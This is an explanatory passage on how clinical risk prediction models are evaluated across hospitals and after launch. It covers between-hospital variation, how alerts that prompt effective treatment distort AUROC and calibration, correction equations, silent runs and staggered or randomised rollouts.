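Simulations would be more informative if their settings came from real hospitals. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the intercept and feature effects varied between 90 hospitals in Ontario, using data from 14,857 patients with heart failure. The hospitals' intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.18. With that much variation, a typical patient's one-year risk of death would be between about 17% and 29% at 95% of the hospitals.

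The effects of individual features varied much less. Of the nine that Austin and colleagues could test, only low sodium had an effect that clearly differed between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Most of the range from 0 to 1.5 in the eight-site experiment therefore seems larger than the differences between these hospitals, although the two scales are not exactly comparable. The tests may also have had too little power to detect some of the variation, and trained nurses had collected the data from charts, which probably removed many of the coding differences found in ordinary records.

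Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, went a step further and checked a simulated result on real hospitals. They divided a model's average squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

error = error in the estimated weights + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

Only the first part of the error shrinks with more training data. In the standard simulation, the other two parts were 4 and 1, so no model could have an average error below 5 without outcomes from the new hospital. Adding hospitals helped more than adding patients from the same ones. With ten training hospitals, increasing patients from 50 to 1,000 lowered the error from 5.82 to 5.45. With 1,000 patients from 50 hospitals, it was 5.05.

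These figures come from a mixed model, which allows for differences between hospitals when it estimates the weights. In the simulations, its advantage over ordinary regression was larger when the hospitals differed more. The researchers tested this by predicting length of stay in eICU, using the 20 hospitals with the most unusual average stays as the test set. The mixed model's error was 5% lower than ordinary regression's. The simulations had predicted the direction of this result but not its size, and the researchers had picked hospitals where they expected the method to work.

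Other researchers fit a data generator directly to real records. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) reports that synthetic patients from a generator gave better estimates of a model's performance under shifted inputs than real data alone. But a generator fitted only to hospital A's records has no information about how outcomes differ at B. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) fitted generators to small eICU hospitals to create enough patients for recalibration. In their study of a real hospital network, one rural hospital had 905 patients when the guidelines called for 15,299. It would also be hard to get reliable simulator settings from a hospital that small.

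A stricter test would fit a simulator to many hospitals, predict the drop at another one and only then run the model there. If the simulator predicts that A's model will score 0.75 at B and the model scores 0.74, the simulator probably has about the right amount of difference between the hospitals, but it could have the wrong kind. For hospitals E and F, a simulator in which the patients differ between the hospitals and one in which the care differs would produce identical records and predict the same AUROC. Their predictions would differ only if someone intervened, for example by giving F's patients the same care as E's.

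## Testing models in use, when treatment changes the outcome

When a doctor acts on a model's alert and the treatment works, the patient avoids the outcome the model predicted, and anyone who later checks the records will count the alert as a false alarm. A model can therefore seem to get worse because it is helping patients, and it can seem to perform differently at two hospitals only because their doctors respond differently to its alerts.

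Suppose hospitals J and K both install the crude two-group model from hospital A, and their patients are exactly like A's. The model flags 200 of every 1,200 patients. Early treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk of sepsis from 50% to 10%. Doctors at J treat 150 of the 200 flagged patients early, while doctors at K, who trust the alerts less, treat 50.

| | Nobody sees the alerts | Hospital J | Hospital K |
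|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients, with / without sepsis | 100 / 100 | 40 / 160 | 80 / 120 |
| Unflagged patients, with / without sepsis | 100 / 900 | 100 / 900 | 100 / 900 |
| Share of alerts that prove correct | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 29% | 44% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

J prevents 60 cases of sepsis and K prevents 20, but the model looks worse at J. The difference in AUROC is almost as large as the drop between the invented hospitals A and B, even though J and K have the same patients, model and treatment. If J's doctors prevented more than 80 of the 100 cases, flagged patients would develop sepsis less often than unflagged ones, and the AUROC would fall below 0.5.

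An engineer at J who noticed that only 20% of flagged patients developed sepsis might lower their predicted risk to 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts would stop and the 60 cases that treatment had prevented would occur again. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount since launch. This test would not prevent the mistake at J, because it would detect a real fall in measured performance even though the model was as good as before.

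Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, patients count as septic only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. Suppose the alerts at hospital A led doctors to order both for 30 flagged patients who met the rest of the definition but would not otherwise have counted as septic. The AUROC would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 even though the model had not improved. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their results for the second Epic model in this way. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after launch, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also stay the same if the alerts prevented some cases and added others.

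### Estimating what would have happened without the alerts

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, first measured how large the problem could become. Using a published hospital model and its real records, they simulated doctors treating some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated. For some of those who had deteriorated, they changed the outcome to show that treatment had worked. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions never changed.

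Their remedy is to estimate how many patients would have had the outcome if the model had not existed. It relies on two equations:

effect of the model = (treatment effect × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect × share treated before launch)

true share of correct alerts = observed share − effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged

Each treatment effect is the average change in risk among the patients who received the treatment in that period. At hospital J, the treatment lowers risk by 40 percentage points, and 150 of 1,200 patients (12.5%) receive it because of the alerts. If nobody received it before launch, the model's effect is −5 points. The model flags 16.7% of patients, so the corrected share is 20% + 5%/16.7% = 50%, which is correct. Similar equations correct the sensitivity and specificity, and applying them at every threshold gives a corrected AUROC. The risk among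 unflagged patients needs no correction because the method assumes that the model changes care only through its alerts.

The hardest part is estimating the treatment effect. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, partly for reasons they never record, so treated patients may do badly even when the treatment helps. Suppose both hospitals estimate the benefit at 30 percentage points when it is really 40. After correction, the share of alerts counted as correct would be 42.5% at J and 47.5% at K. The correction would remove most of the original gap but leave a false difference of 5 points. The error in each hospital's corrected share equals the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert, so it is larger at J, where each alert leads to more extra treatments on average.

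Ansari and colleagues tested the equations on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors, varying how strongly the doctors responded to alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimates differed from the true values by about 40% for sensitivity and about 65% for the share of correct alerts. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new factor, such as a blood marker, prompted the same treatment. The area under the precision-recall curve was the least stable, because very few patients have scores above the highest thresholds.

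This shows that the equations work when their assumptions hold, but the simulation did not test the most doubtful assumption. Real doctors learn things the model lacks by looking at the patient. The simulation included a term for such information, but the researchers gave it a weight of zero in every scenario. The scenario with a second influence also uses the pre-launch risk of unflagged patients, so a later change in patient mix could bias the result. The method currently handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit models like Epic's that keep updating their scores.

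Simpler corrections also have problems. A developer could add treatment to the model's inputs, but the model would probably learn to associate treatment with high risk, because doctors choose sick patients to treat. Its predictions would then be even further from the outcomes of successfully treated patients. A hospital could monitor whether patients do better after the launch, but deaths may fall simply because winter has ended. Even if the model is accurate, deaths may not fall, because doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer.

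### Hiding the output from randomly chosen patients

A hospital can measure the model's accuracy more directly by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients and scoring the model only on them. These patients resemble the others on average, so the hospital does not need to know why doctors treat some people and not others. If J and K both did this, the model would score about 0.70 at each hospital, and they would know that the gap between their ordinary results came from how doctors responded to the alerts.

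Ansari and colleagues object that this amounts to a permanent randomised trial. Once doctors rely on a model, hiding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of attention. J would need to hide alerts for about 380 flagged patients to measure the share of correct alerts to within 5 percentage points. About 115 of them would develop sepsis that the alerts would have prevented. At K, where doctors act on fewer alerts, the figure would be about 38. The objection is therefore strongest at hospitals where doctors act on more alerts, which are also the hospitals whose ordinary results are most misleading.

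The objection is much weaker before anyone knows whether a model helps. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* describes a Dutch pilot trial that randomly assigns emergency patients to two equal groups and shows doctors a computer's risk score for only one group. The researchers planned to study both the score's accuracy and its effect on treatment. A hospital could run a similar trial for a limited period to estimate the effect of acting on the alerts, then rely on a calculated correction.

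If a trial randomises individual patients, doctors who see alerts for half their patients may learn to look for the same warning signs in the other half. Patients whose alerts are hidden would then also receive more treatment, and the trial would underestimate the model's accuracy in that group. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but wards differ from each other more than individual patients do, so the trial has to be larger.

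### When the model reads the doctor's suspicion

Doctors' actions can affect a model's results even when nobody sees its output. An order for a blood culture can help a model predict sepsis accurately without telling the doctor anything new, as can antibiotics, which were among the first Epic model's inputs.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform with such information. They used billing charges from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The charges listed what staff had done on the first day, such as a chest X-ray or a troponin test for heart damage, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The models also used basic facts about the patient and the admission.

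| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC of published models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charge models came close to the published full-record models despite having less data. They had charges only up to midnight, so for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm they had half an hour of data, while the published models had a full 24 hours. But the two sets of models used different patients, and the full-record models came from only two hospitals. The results also do not prove that full-record models rely on doctors' actions, because laboratory results and orders may contain much of the same information. Some charges also reflect how ill a patient obviously is. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model needs to do better than these figures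 before anyone claims that it adds to what doctors already know.

Orders also mean different things in different settings. Models that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained on all patients did worse on heart attack patients than models trained only on that group. Similarly, a model that learned from lactate orders at hospital B, where clinicians order the test when they are suspicious, would lose a useful clue at hospital A, where the test is nearly routine.

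An ordinary check for information leaks will not detect this. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* points out that the order was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so using it breaks no rule about timing. But a doctor places the order only after suspecting something, so a hospital that wants earlier warnings has to test the model on predictions made before that suspicion.

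Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for the first Epic model in the evaluation mentioned earlier, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that doctors suspected infection. In 85% of stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the definition, and 0.47 using only scores from before the first order.

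Earlier predictions are harder and based on less information, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not directly measure how much the model relied on doctors. At the first order, the typical septic patient's record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.06 more, which suggests that it did rely on orders, but much of its loss may reflect the earlier prediction time. Even the comparison model may have picked up some of the clinicians' suspicion, since nurses often check patients who worry them more closely.

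The second Epic model depends much less on clinicians' recognition of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues moved the onset of sepsis back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems. But the model was sending live alerts, which could have prompted some of those orders. If an alert leads a doctor to order a lactate test, the analysis counts the alert as an early prediction even though it caused the order. The same analysis would be more convincing if the model ran silently.

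The choice of sign also matters, because a doctor may worry for hours before ordering a test, and some hospitals order lactate routinely. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends repeating the analysis with several signs, such as the first note that mentions a suspicion and the first treatment. To test the stronger claim that a model detects a change before the staff do, it proposes an independent check in which reviewers see a patient's record only as it stood at, say, 6 am on the third day after an operation. Without knowing what happened later, they would judge whether the patient had already departed from a normal recovery. Researchers could then see whether the model raised its alert after the change was recognisable but before anyone acted on it.

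### Four systems after they went live

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

| System | AUROC before launch / first 6 months / later | Calibration slope before launch / first 6 months / later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
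| Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

Calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than ranking. Kopanitsa also found that calibration was worse in months when more inputs were missing and, in three of the four systems, when data arrived later. Changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics had almost no association with calibration. In the pooled analyses, measures of data flow explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of patient mix.

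Kopanitsa presents these results as associations. They are useful as a warning system because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day but may wait weeks to learn a patient's outcome. They are weaker evidence about causes because each system had only about two dozen monthly results, and anything that rose steadily over the period would tend to correlate with a steady decline in calibration. The measures of patient mix may also have missed changes in how ill the patients were.

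The study did not model the effect of the alerts on outcomes, although the ward and sepsis systems were prompting staff to act. Effective treatment would produce much the same pattern of decline. At hospital K, where no data were missing, a useful alert lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.66 and the calibration slope from 1.00 to 0.82. Part of the decline in the ward and sepsis systems could therefore be due to effective treatment, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much.

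Some models do not decline over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on later years' records from two German hospitals. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models, but not enough to change their estimated usefulness. The researchers ran the models on stored records, so the predictions could not have influenced the care patients received. This might explain why the results differ from Kopanitsa's, but the hospitals, models and years were also different.

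### Silent running, staggered starts and randomised changes

In a silent run, a hospital connects the model to its live data and stores the predictions without showing them to anyone. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024.

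Doctors' responses to a model cannot explain a drop in its performance during a silent run. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes, in which the system did worse than it had on older records. The researchers attribute the loss to changes in documentation and patient mix, but the silent run did not test whether these or other factors caused it.

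Live data can also expose faults that stored data conceal. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* compared a model with many inputs and a simpler one at a British hospital trust. Some inputs to the larger model were often missing from the live data but present in records that the researchers extracted later, apparently because they became available only afterwards. This contributed to the larger model's greater loss of performance. A silent run followed by a live one can therefore divide a drop into two parts:

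total drop = (score on stored records − silent score) + (silent score − live score)

The first part includes differences in the data feed, and the second includes the response to alerts. Both also include anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the season.

Running a model silently is hard once a hospital depends on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. The old version's scores stayed hidden, but its results were still not free of treatment effects, because the new version's alerts could change the outcomes of patients whom both versions flagged.

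A staggered introduction helps separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time. Suppose J switches its alerts on in July while K keeps running the model silently until January. Between the first and second halves of the year, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.55 at J and from 0.70 to 0.68 at K. If J's AUROC would have fallen as much as K's without alerts, the alerts account for 0.13 of J's drop and other changes for 0.02. The calculation fails if something else happened only at J, such as a new laboratory system. Randomizing the order of introduction across many sites makes such a coincidence less likely to matter.

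The trial described earlier, in which 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order, has this design. The second Epic model also went live at different times, beginning in Oregon in August 2023 and reaching Michigan in November 2024, but nobody planned the sequence as an experiment. The study has data from each of the four health systems only after the launch there, so it lacks the earlier results needed to separate the effect of the launch from other differences between the systems.

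Researchers can also randomise a change in practice. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* describes a trial at several hospitals that began in February 2024. In one group, the researchers cancel the analysis of a blood culture if a model predicts less than a 5% chance that it is positive, while in the other, the laboratory analyses every culture. Any systematic difference in patients' outcomes between the groups should come from using the model in this way.

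The second group also makes it possible to check the model properly. If every hospital cancelled low-risk cultures, nobody would know how many would have been positive, so the model's mistakes among those patients would go unrecorded. Later researchers would have results only for patients the model had rated as likely to have an infection, and a new model trained on those results could make the same mistakes.
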